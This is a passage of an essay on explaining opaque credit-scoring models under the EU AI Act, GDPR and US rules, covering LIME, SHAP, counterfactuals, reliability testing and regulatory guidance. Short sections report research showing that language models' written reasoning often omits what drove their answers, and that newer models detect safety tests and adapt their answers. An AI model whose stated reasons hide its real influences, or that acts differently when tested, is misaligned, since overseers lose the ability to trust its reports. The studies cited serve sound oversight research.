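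The view is also hard to reconcile with the AI Act's two-person check, which applies to remote biometric identification. In practice, such identification relies on neural networks. If no opaque model could comply with Articles 13 and 14, the Act would contain detailed rules for using systems it had already made unlawful, which legislators are unlikely to have intended. A defender could limit the view to uses where a good interpretable model exists, which is close to Rudin's own position, but the articles do not make that distinction.

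A model in a readable form can still be too large to understand. Rudin cites the old finding that people can hold about seven things in mind at once, and *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) calls additive models such as EBMs highly interpretable only if they are "adequately simple". An EBM with 300 inputs has 300 curves. The officer could look up this applicant's value on each curve, which the boosted trees don't allow, but would struggle to see what the total depends on. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested interpretable methods on 216 datasets and limited decision trees to six levels of questions, because deeper trees can have hundreds or thousands of branching points and ends. A rule that allowed only "interpretable models" would therefore need to limit their size, which the AI Act does not do.

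### Who should have to prove what

Rudin proposes closing the gap in the law by banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The vendor would then have to show that no such model exists, whereas now a critic has to build one. Rudin thinks this is necessary because vendors profit from secrecy. A company that charges for each score would struggle to sell a model made of three rules that anyone can copy, so Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum for models that they then publish. Rudin concedes that a ban applied too broadly could drive companies out of areas where machine learning would help.

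A weaker proposal would let the vendor sell its 500-tree model if it also reported the accuracy of interpretable models. The bank could then decide whether the difference in accuracy was worth the loss of readability. It could already require this report by contract and compare it with the model's own accuracy, which the instructions for use must state.

Both proposals depend on how hard the vendor tries to find a good interpretable model. A vendor that wants to sell trees can build a poor scorecard and truthfully report that it performed badly. Billa and colleagues found that no interpretable method is consistently the best at classification, so one method's poor result is weak evidence that the others would also fail. The bank could ask the vendor to try several methods, or give an independent team the same data. Someone would also have to decide what counts as equal performance. If an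 interpretable model reaches an AUC of 0.80 and the trees reach 0.81, the first proposal bans the trees only if the law counts a gap of 0.01 as equal.

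## The view that explanations added afterwards are enough

The vendor could avoid arguing about such small gaps by keeping its 500 trees and adding a tool that explains each score. People who think this is enough point out that no rule expressly requires anyone to follow the computation. Depending on the rule, the bank must be able to interpret the output, explain the main elements of its decision or give the principal reasons for a refusal. The EU's Court of Justice even ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that describing every step would not satisfy the GDPR.

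Post-hoc methods can supply this kind of information for any model, because most of them only need to run the model many times and compare the results. The vendor can keep its trees secret, and the bank does not have to give up any accuracy. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell made an influential case for one such method, which tells people what would have changed the result. According to *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022), they argued that explanations should help people understand, contest and change decisions, and that this method can do so.

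As Rudin argued, an explanation produced afterwards may be wrong, so this view depends on how faithfully the explanation methods represent the model.

### Three explanations of one refusal

A model much smaller than the bank's can show how the methods work. Suppose it takes only an applicant's income and debt and returns a refusal risk, and the bank refuses anyone whose risk is 50% or more. The table gives six of the model's outputs.

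| | Debt €5,000 | Debt €15,000 | Debt €20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income €50,000 | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Income €25,000 | 30% | 60% | 70% |

The applicant earns €25,000 and owes €20,000, so the refusal risk is 70%.

**LIME**, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, builds a local surrogate. This is a simple model that imitates the opaque one only for cases close to this applicant. The software takes four steps:

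1. It makes many copies of the application with small random changes to the income and the debt.
2. It runs every copy through the opaque model and records the risk.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
4. It finds the simple formula that best predicts the recorded risks.

Here the formula might add 2 points of risk for every extra €1,000 of debt and subtract about 1 point for every extra €1,000 of income. These two numbers are the explanation, and they depend on the size of the random changes, especially for decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps. If the risk drops sharply at an income of €27,000, copies that vary the income by €500 would show no effect, and copies that vary it by €5,000 would show a large one.

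**SHAP** divides the score among the inputs. It uses a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a group's winnings fairly among its members. The software starts from a baseline, such as a reference applicant who earns €50,000 and owes €5,000, with a risk of 20%. It then switches the inputs to the real applicant's values one at a time and notes how much each switch changes the risk. The size of each change depends on the order of the switches, so the software averages over all possible orders. The share of input *j* is

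φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a group of |S| inputs that the software has already switched, and v(S) is the model's output after those switches. The sum covers every group that leaves out *j*. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *j*.

The baseline risk is 20%. It is 30% with the applicant's income alone, 40% with the debt alone and 70% with both. With two inputs there are only two orders, so each fraction is ½:

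- Income: ½ × (30 − 20) + ½ × (70 − 40) = 5 + 15 = 20 points
- Debt: ½ × (40 − 20) + ½ × (70 − 30) = 10 + 20 = 30 points

The shares add up to 50 points, the full rise from 20% to 70%. Income alone adds 10 points and debt alone adds 20. The other 20 points appear only when the two are combined, and the formula splits them equally.

If the bank instead uses a reference applicant who also earns €50,000 but owes €15,000, the baseline risk is 30%. It is 60% with the applicant's income alone, 40% with the debt alone and still 70% with both. Income receives ½ × (60 − 30) + ½ × (70 − 40) = 30 points, and debt receives ½ × (40 − 30) + ½ × (70 − 60) = 10 points. The main reason for the refusal is now income instead of debt, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. In practice SHAP usually averages over many reference applicants from the training data, but someone still has to choose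 them.

A **counterfactual explanation** describes a change to the application that would have reversed the decision. This applicant could be told, "If you had owed €5,000 instead of €20,000, your refusal risk would have been 30% and we would have granted the loan." Software finds such explanations by searching for the most similar application that gets a different result. This method needs no baseline, but someone has to define "similar". An income of €50,000 would also have reversed the decision, with a refusal risk of 40%, and it is not obvious whether owing €15,000 less is a smaller change than earning €25,000 more.

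### How often the methods conflict

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use after-the-fact explanation methods at work, and 21 had come across conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

The researchers then applied six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to several kinds of model. One dataset had seven features for each of 4,937 defendants from the COMPAS data, and another had 20 features for each of 1,000 German loan applicants. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, they used each method to rank the seven features and compared the rankings. For 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for at least some defendants, so features near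 the top of one tended to be near the bottom of the other. On the loan data, the methods put even fewer features in the same position, perhaps because 20 features can be ordered in many more ways.

The methods measure different things, so these conflicts don't show that any particular one is wrong. Some measure how the output responds to a tiny change in an input, and others measure how much each input contributes to the output's distance from a baseline. Four of the six rely on the slope of the model's output, which is no use for decision trees because their output is flat between jumps. A bank whose model combines 500 trees would therefore choose mainly between LIME and SHAP.

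Experts had no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues asked 25 data scientists and researchers to compare explanations that had been selected because they conflicted. About a third of the reasons participants gave for preferring one explanation concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. People who choose by intuition will tend to reject explanations that reveal something unexpected, which are the most useful ones. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb and five described no clear way of resolving them.

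Using only one explanation method still leaves a problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that when inputs overlap, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose income and average account balance carry nearly the same information. The vendor trains the model twice and gets two equally accurate versions, but one relies more on income and the other more on the balance. A faithful ranking has to change between versions, so a ranking that stays the same is wrong about at least one of them. The bank can keep its ranking faithful and stable by leaving it incomplete, for instance by telling the applicant that "your income and account balance" counted most, without putting one above the other.

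### What an attribution does not tell the applicant

People tend to read an attribution as advice. Cutting the applicant's debt to €5,000 would lower the risk by 40 points, while doubling the income would lower it by only 30. But with the second baseline, the applicant learns that income added 30 points and debt only 10, and might conclude that paying off debt would hardly help. The SHAP shares are correct by their own definition, but they don't show how much each change would lower the risk.

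Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is very general. Their theorem covers every method with two properties. The shares must add up to the difference between the output and the baseline, and if the model adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's share must depend only on its own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks, both have these properties.

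Suppose someone sees only the attribution and has to decide whether the risk rises or falls as debt increases slightly. Sensitivity is the chance of correctly recognising a rise, and specificity is the chance of correctly recognising a fall, each for the hardest model of that kind. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, so in the worst case the attribution is no better than guessing. The proof takes one model in which the risk rises near the applicant and another in which it falls. It then adjusts each model's behaviour far from the applicant, towards the baseline, until both receive the same attribution, so someone who sees only that number cannot tell the two models apart.

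To test whether this matters in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They moved one input at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range, recorded each network's output, and checked whether the attributions predicted it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple slopes sometimes did much better on tabular data, but the researchers knew of no way to tell in advance when they would.

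The theorem concerns the worst case among models flexible enough to take many shapes, so it does not show that every attribution misleads. Attributions work for linear models, for example. The theorem also assumes that outputs can change continuously, so it does not strictly cover decision trees, and the experiments used only neural networks. But the small loan model shows that the same mistake is possible with just six outputs, which a decision tree could easily produce.

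Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. They calculate that, if the output cannot jump, about 20,000 runs would show with over 90% reliability whether a 5% change in ten inputs shifts the output by more than 1%. The output of decision trees does jump, but only at the thresholds written in them, so the vendor could find out exactly how the score depends on a single input by testing one value between each pair of neighbouring thresholds.

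### When the bank chooses the explanation

Data scientists debugging their own model want the best explanation they can get. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative context and contrast it with adversarial ones, such as when a bank refuses someone a loan. The applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so the bank has a reason to prefer one that is hard to contest.

Bordt and colleagues show how much choice the bank has by applying four explanation methods to one person's result from a boosted-tree model with 12 inputs. One version of SHAP attributed a large share of the result to the first input, while a method based on counterfactuals attributed the largest share to the ninth. A bank could report either explanation without lying. They argue that a complicated model generally has no single "true internal reason" for a decision, so the applicant cannot prove that the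 bank chose the wrong explanation. Other researchers have shown that providers can also deliberately make post-hoc explanations misleading.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that these methods cannot achieve the law's transparency goals in adversarial contexts. They write that a society unwilling to give the deployer any discretion has to forbid the black box and require an interpretable or otherwise constrained model. Their argument is strongest for letters to applicants and weaker for the loan officer, because the bank loses money on bad scores and mostly wants its officers to notice them. The vendor's incentives are more mixed, since an explanation that makes the model look sensible also helps to sell it.

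### Taking the choice away

Defenders can reply that the bank should not choose the method and the baseline. A regulator, a standard or a contract could fix both before anyone applies for a loan. US law already does something like this for credit scorecards. The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to find the principal reasons for a refusal. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results.

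Fixed rules prevent the bank from picking a convenient reason case by case, and they let an auditor recompute the answer. But the baseline is still just as arbitrary, and the two American baselines can produce different reasons for the same applicant. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) goes further and proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree more. That would give the bank fewer conflicting explanations, but methods that agree can still all be wrong.

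Fidelity tests are a better answer to Rudin's objection that the officer cannot tell when an explanation is wrong. For LIME, the software can make new altered copies of the application and measure how well the simple formula predicts the model's outputs for them. If the formula is off by 10 points on average, the officer's screen can show a warning instead of the explanation. For SHAP, the vendor can check whether changing the inputs with the largest shares moves the score more than changing the others.

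Explanation methods can also be tested on models that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several popular methods produce plausible explanations of neural networks whose weights are still random. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" related to emotions. The standard analysis at the time did not correct for the number of comparisons it made. Méloux and colleagues propose treating explanations as statistical estimates, with a stated uncertainty and a comparison against other possible explanations. Nannini's 2024 review of the legal and technical literature, *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*, lists unstable explanations and the lack of a common way to evaluate them among the field's main problems.

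Counterfactuals avoid most of these difficulties because they are true of the model by construction, and an authority with access to the same version of the model can confirm one by running it once. The applicant still needs to know that a counterfactual may stop being true when the vendor retrains the model. Changing only one input may also be hard in practice. For example, someone who pays off €15,000 of debt from savings also lowers their account balance, which the model may count against them.

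The bank can still choose among many true counterfactuals, but rules could limit this too. They could require the bank to change each unfavourable item on the file separately, rerun the model, and report every change that would have reversed the refusal. That would take a few hundred runs for each applicant, which takes very little computation with decision trees. These single changes would miss refusals that only a combination of changes could reverse, so the bank would also have to search for the smallest such combination.

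### When a language model gives its own reasons

A bank might also use a large language model to read payslips and bank statements and write an assessment. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an officer can read it. But the written reasoning is also an output of the model, and it may not match the computation that led to the answer.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning accurately explains its answer by adding something that influences the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models a series of example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then often chose A on new questions even when it was wrong. Their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for the wrong answer.

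In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran a similar test on newer models trained to reason at length. They inserted hints into multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Newer models have since replaced both, so these percentages may no longer be typical.

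Written reasoning can be more reliable on harder tasks. Scott Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that when a model cannot solve a problem without writing out intermediate steps, those steps reveal much more about how it reached the answer. But a bias against a postcode needs no intermediate steps, so it is among the influences most easily left out of written reasoning. The bank can check for this bias by changing only the postcode and running the assessment many times. If the recommendations shift but the postcode never appears in the written reasons, the reasons are incomplete.

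### Looking inside the model

Researchers also study the inside of neural networks instead of comparing their outputs. A language model contains many neurons, small units that each compute one number, called an activation, from the numbers they receive. For years most researchers thought that a typical neuron responded to many unrelated things. In a 2023 OpenAI project, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable, even by the most generous measure.

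In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view was mistaken. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job and another 7% had two related ones. Researchers did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on what counts as a single job.

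Anthropic published separate evidence in November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates each neuron and what the neuron contributes to the output. One neuron promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks confusing to someone who studies only the texts that activate it, but its effect is simple. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Shone and Dunlap also found that a model usually stores a fact across many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to that fact.

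Such findings are more convincing when they establish causes. Hugging Face's *J-Space* suggests checking that a supposed representation of a concept affects the answer, rather than just accompanying it, and that it works the same way in different contexts. Shone and Dunlap tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire similarly removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the main groups of neurons of one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Short descriptions of individual neurons could also be used to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, when the alternative was random text.

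Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, a person may be unable to follow all of them together, as with the bank's 500 trees. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or part of a word) if error may rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. At one second each, reading the descriptions of 286,000 neurons would take about 80 hours for a single token.

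A narrow task may need far fewer neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of grammar. Nobody seems to have shown whether assessing a loan application takes closer to 100 neurons or to the 286,000. It is also uncertain how far the results apply to commercial models with secret designs, although testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, expects at least some of the work to carry over.

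These methods already help specialists look for faults. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. Neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text, so reading a model's neurons is not always the best way to check it. The research does not apply to the bank's current credit model, which uses decision trees and has no neurons.

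### Which duties each explanation could meet

The table gives a rough judgement for each kind of explanation.

| Explanation | Duties it could help to meet | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Helping the officer interpret a score under Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act | Depends on its settings, and needs a fidelity check for each applicant |
| SHAP with a fixed baseline | Principal reasons under US law; the relevance of inputs in the AI Act's technical documentation | Does not show what would change the result |
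| Counterfactuals | The applicant's explanation under the GDPR and Article 86 | Leave out most of what the model considered |
| A language model's stated reasoning | None by itself, though it can point the officer to things to check | May omit what drove the answer |
| Study of a model's internals | The provider's risk checks and its documentation for regulators | Too long and specialised for officers or applicants |

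To satisfy the GDPR, the bank would probably have to combine counterfactuals with a list of the data used and a plain description of the procedure. It should also define its terms. The sample notice to the applicant stated that two late payments raised the estimate "the most", which could be true with one baseline and false with another. If the bank writes that removing those payments would have lowered the estimate more than correcting any other single item, an authority can check the claim by running the model.

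The AI Act's requirement that officers can interpret the output is harder to assess. The bank may not need any of these methods on the lenient reading, and on the strict reading they would be enough only if a court accepts a reliable summary of the main factors. Gyevnar and colleagues also point out that many explanation tools themselves meet the Act's definition of an AI system, so it is unclear whether the vendor should assess the tool and the credit model separately or as one product. Assessing them together makes more sense when the officer relies on both, because a good model with a misleading explanation can still lead to a bad decision.

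Post-hoc explanations can probably meet most of a bank's duties to loan applicants, provided someone outside the bank can check the explanations. They are less useful for deciding whether to trust the model. A perfectly faithful explanation can show that two late payments raised an applicant's estimated risk of default to 12 in 100, but only past borrowers' outcomes can show whether about 12 in 100 such applicants default.

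## The view that testing and documentation are enough

If borrowers' outcomes show whether a score deserves trust, the vendor may not need an explanation tool. On this view, the bank is justified in relying on its 500-tree model when it has good evidence that the model works. Much of the AI Act fits this view, because Article 13 mostly requires documentation, which a vendor can supply even for a model that nobody can follow.

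### What makes an opaque model reliable

The philosopher Juan Durán calls a well-developed version of this view "computational reliabilism". Durán and Nico Formanek first proposed it for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019), and Durán applies it to machine learning in *Beyond transparency* (2025). On this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, meaning one that produces true outputs most of the time. For a credit score, "true" would presumably mean that the estimated chances of default match the default rates that follow. Besides having a good record, the algorithm must tend to be right across the range of cases in which people use it, so a model that did well only because it was tested in a boom would not qualify.

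Durán sorts the evidence for reliability into three types of indicator:

- **Technical performance** includes error rates, the handling of data, and how well the model copes with unfamiliar cases.
- **Scientific practice** covers the knowledge that experts put into the model. At the bank, a lending specialist might check whether the vendor's data count a payment that is one day late as a default.
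- **Social construction of reliability** means that other people debate the results, repeat the tests and accept or reject the model.

Accuracy belongs to the first type, and Durán thinks it can mislead on its own. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 ID photos to separate "criminals" from "non-criminals", and it reached an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had apparently found a real pattern in the original photos. Durán argues that the result still doesn't justify believing that a person is a criminal, because the network had no connection to what psychologists, lawyers or social scientists know about crime. On this version of the view, a high AUC alone would not be enough for a bank either.

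Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that explanation tools don't remove the need for such evidence. A tool that explains an opaque model may itself be opaque or wrong, so its user needs a reason to trust it, and a second tool that explains the first has the same problem. The fidelity tests for LIME and SHAP support this argument, since the vendor tests an explanation to learn whether it is right. But the argument doesn't apply to a short scorecard, which needs no separate tool to explain it. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, also point out that Durán and Jongsma argue that reliability doesn't require transparency but in one passage call transparency necessary.

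### The argument from medicine

Doctors often rely on treatments that work before anyone can explain them. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that they prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and that nobody is yet certain why lithium stabilises mood. Relying on plausible theories, by contrast, has harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong.

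London accepts that some experts should explain their decisions. Structural engineers can say why a bridge will hold because they know most of the relevant causes. Where such knowledge is incomplete, as in much of medicine, London considers careful testing a better guide than a convincing explanation. A general preference for simpler models would then lead to avoidable deaths whenever the simpler model was less accurate.

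Lending is like medicine in that no theory predicts which borrowers will fall ill or lose their jobs. But London's argument works only if the opaque model is more accurate. If a scorecard reaches an AUC of 0.80 and the trees reach 0.81, the bank loses little by choosing the scorecard, and it can test the scorecard just as thoroughly. The evidence for drugs is also usually better, because a randomised trial compares people who took the drug with similar people who did not, whereas a vendor typically tests a credit model on old loan records. Véliz and colleagues add that many algorithms change as they take in new data, while aspirin works the same way every year. People also decide how an algorithm works, which they cannot do for aspirin.

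### A test file for the credit model

Suppose the vendor supplies a file with these invented entries. The last column gives the AI Act provisions that each part helps to meet.

| Part of the file | Entry for the credit model | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | AUC of 0.81 on loans made after those in the training data | Articles 13(3) and 15 |
| Accuracy by group | AUC of 0.82 for applicants with long credit histories, 0.70 for those with short ones | Articles 13(3) and 14(4)(a) |
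| Calibration | Of 10,000 borrowers who scored 0.12, 1,200 defaulted within a year | Article 13(3); on the lenient reading, also Articles 13(1) and 14(4)(c) |
| Stress tests | In a severe recession, about 20 in 100 borrowers with that score might default | Articles 13(3) and 15 |
| Drift monitoring | A monthly check for changes in applicants, scores and defaults, with limits that trigger a review | Article 26 for the bank, Article 72 for the vendor |
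| Logs | Date, model version, inputs, score and the officer's decision | Article 12 |

Calibration, the match between estimated and actual rates, helps most in meeting the lenient reading of "interpret", because the loan officer can use it to understand what a score of 0.12 means. On the strict reading, the file satisfies neither Article 13(1) nor Article 14(4)(c), since nothing in it explains why this applicant scored 0.12. The file also doesn't settle what Annex IV means by the relevance of the model's parameters. An applicant with a right to an explanation under the GDPR or Article 86 would need more information, such as how removing two late payments would change the score. The bank must also give the officer the authority to overrule the score, which the file cannot do.

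*Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (Herrera and Calderón, 2025) proposes a way to divide this material among the people who need it. Its framework, LoBOX ("Lack of Belief: Opacity & eXplainability"), has three stages. First, the developer removes avoidable opacity, such as poor documentation or a confusing screen. Second, the developer limits the use of a model that remains too complex to follow and checks it with tools such as SHAP. Third, outside audits, appeals and human oversight give people grounds to trust the institution when they can't understand the model. Developers and auditors get technical explanations, while the people affected get plain reasons and a way to contest the result.

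In one of Herrera and Calderón's scenarios, which is close to the bank's, several banks use a deep learning model to decide on loans. The model's explanations differ widely between similar applicants, and marginalised groups do worse for reasons that nobody can trace to one variable. They would have the regulator require public figures on approval gaps, an ombudsperson for complaints, regular audits with artificial applications, and recertification of updates. If the problems persisted, the developer would have to retrain or simplify the model.

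These measures could reveal unfairness that no single explanation would show. But an ombudsperson who receives a complaint still needs to find out whether the refusal was justified, and a fair procedure does not make that possible if the explanations are unreliable. The scenario is also hypothetical, and Herrera and Calderón describe LoBOX as a conceptual proposal that nobody has yet fully put into practice.

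### What an average leaves out

A good test file gives the officer a reason to take the score seriously. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) calls such reasons "defeasible", meaning that further information can outweigh them. But the file does not give the applicant a reason for this refusal. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, raise a similar problem with a cancer model that tells one sick patient that they are healthy. The model still meets the definition of reliability because it is right most of the time, but that does not help the patient.

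An average can also hide an error that affects a whole group. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 borrowers who scored 0.12 were recent immigrants and only 30 of them defaulted, while 1,170 of the other 9,000 did:

- Recent immigrants: 30 ÷ 1,000 = 3%
- Other borrowers: 1,170 ÷ 9,000 = 13%
- All borrowers: 1,200 ÷ 10,000 = 12%

The model looks perfectly calibrated at this score, but it overstates the immigrants' risk fourfold. The bank refuses applicants with a predicted risk above 8%, so it would turn away people whose real risk is 3%. The vendor could find the error by checking the results for recent immigrants separately, but only if it had recorded who they were and had enough cases. With 50 loans to a group like this, a true default rate of 12% could by chance appear as anything from 4% to 20%.

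*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) proposes a way to certify AI agents without looking inside them, and it includes the same warning. Its reliability figure is an average over the kind of queries used to calculate it. The figure does not measure reliability for each query or subgroup, and it becomes less trustworthy when the queries change.

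Even a score that is accurate for everyone does not determine what to do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a model that detects a raised risk of infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once for safety, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Similarly, a credit model can estimate a 12% chance of default, but the bank decides that 8% is the most it will accept. The bank also owes the applicant a reason for that limit, which accuracy tests cannot provide.

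### Conditions that the tests did not cover

A model can pass its tests by using a pattern that doesn't hold elsewhere. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues studied neural networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. One network, trained on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health, reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two places but only 0.815 on images from Indiana University. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Networks could identify almost perfectly which of the two an image came from, so a network could do well partly by recognising the hospital.

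Another pneumonia model shows why the purpose of a test matters. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. Using the ranking to decide who could go home might have killed some of them. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate but readable model in which they could correct the weight given to asthma. London replied that the network correctly predicted who dies under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision. London would therefore limit each model to the decisions it has been tested for. This is good advice, but a hospital can follow it only if it notices that the decisions differ, and in this case a readable model made that easier.

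A model can also become inaccurate when conditions change. Véliz and colleagues imagine a cancer model that correctly predicts more severe cancer in a postcode with a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the model may start to overestimate how serious cancers there are. Some patients may then have unnecessary surgery, and this overtreatment is hard to recognise. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials would reveal it.

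The bank has much the same problem because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If its model wrongly refuses a group, testing on existing loans can't reveal the mistake. The bank could learn more from a small trial in which it lends to a random sample of applicants whose predicted risk is just above its limit. If it lent €2,000 each to 1,000 people with a true risk of 12%, about 120 would default. That would cost the bank up to €240,000 in lost principal and leave some borrowers worse off.

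Language models are harder still to test. *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may adapt their answers. A language model that assesses payslips might do the same, although the bank's decision trees cannot.

### Monitoring, outside testers and opaque people

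Defenders of testing can answer that it should continue for as long as the bank uses the model. Such monitoring would catch many changes, though not immediately. The bank can see within days that it is getting more self-employed applicants, but if the score predicts default within a year, the bank must wait a year to compare this month's scores with actual defaults. Monitoring may also be getting harder for advanced AI systems, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on pre-release tests by the institute, a UK government body.

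Outside testers are a good answer to a different worry, that the vendor chooses which results to show. Durán and Pozzi warn of a "tyranny of the few", in which the few indicators that happen to be available have too much influence on the verdict. The pneumonia network looked excellent until researchers tried it on a third institution's images, and a vendor with a product to sell has less reason to run such a test. The AI Act does not solve this problem for credit scoring, because it lets the vendor assess its own compliance. The bank could require an independent test in its contract with the vendor. The contract should also give the testers access to the model's internals. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI tools for lawyers, argues that tests of outputs alone miss some failures and therefore overstate reliability.

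People's reasoning is opaque too. London notes that doctors constantly judge how a patient's age or other illnesses will affect a treatment, and that neither they nor anyone else can inspect how they reach those judgments. Durán and Jongsma similarly object to holding medical AI to a higher standard of transparency than people. A model is in some ways easier to check than a loan officer. An auditor can give it the same file a thousand times, changing only the postcode, whereas an officer would get tired or realise what the auditor was looking for.

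This comparison makes it hard to defend a rule that permits any human decision but no opaque model, but it does not show that the two deserve equal treatment. An officer who hears about the applicant's new job can reconsider the case, while the model can use only the inputs its designers chose. An error in a widely sold model can also exclude the same person from every bank that uses it, whereas one officer's prejudice affects only that officer's applicants. In a 2025 review of the medical debate, Blackman finds a compelling case against letting black-box algorithms act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that nobody can explain. This conclusion would favour keeping the officer, provided the officer actually reconsiders cases.

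### How regulators of banks and medical devices handle opacity

US bank regulators already accept models whose workings a bank cannot fully see. On 17 April 2026 the three federal agencies that supervise banks replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of using models (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, describes how a bank checks a model by examining whether its design is sound, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and continuing to monitor it. According to the guidance, studying the theory behind the design may be less practical for some models than measuring interpretability or comparing the model with others.

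It also acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data or methods. The bank should still learn about the model's design, the data behind it and its performance, and should check for itself that the model remains accurate. The people who challenge a model need expertise, independence and enough authority in the bank to get the model changed. A bank in the EU could apply all of these practices to its 500-tree model.

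The guidance is a weaker precedent than it looks, though. It is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticize a bank for ignoring it alone, but they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, on which the agencies plan to consult, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, one of the three agencies. The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

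Medical regulators allow opaque software if there is evidence that it works. Under US law, software that gives doctors recommendations can avoid regulation as a medical device only if doctors can independently review the basis for those recommendations, among other conditions. Software that fails this condition is generally regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rather than banned, and the FDA can require proof that it works. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which uses neural networks to detect eye disease caused by diabetes without a specialist reading the images. In a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites, it detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and cleared about 90% of the others.

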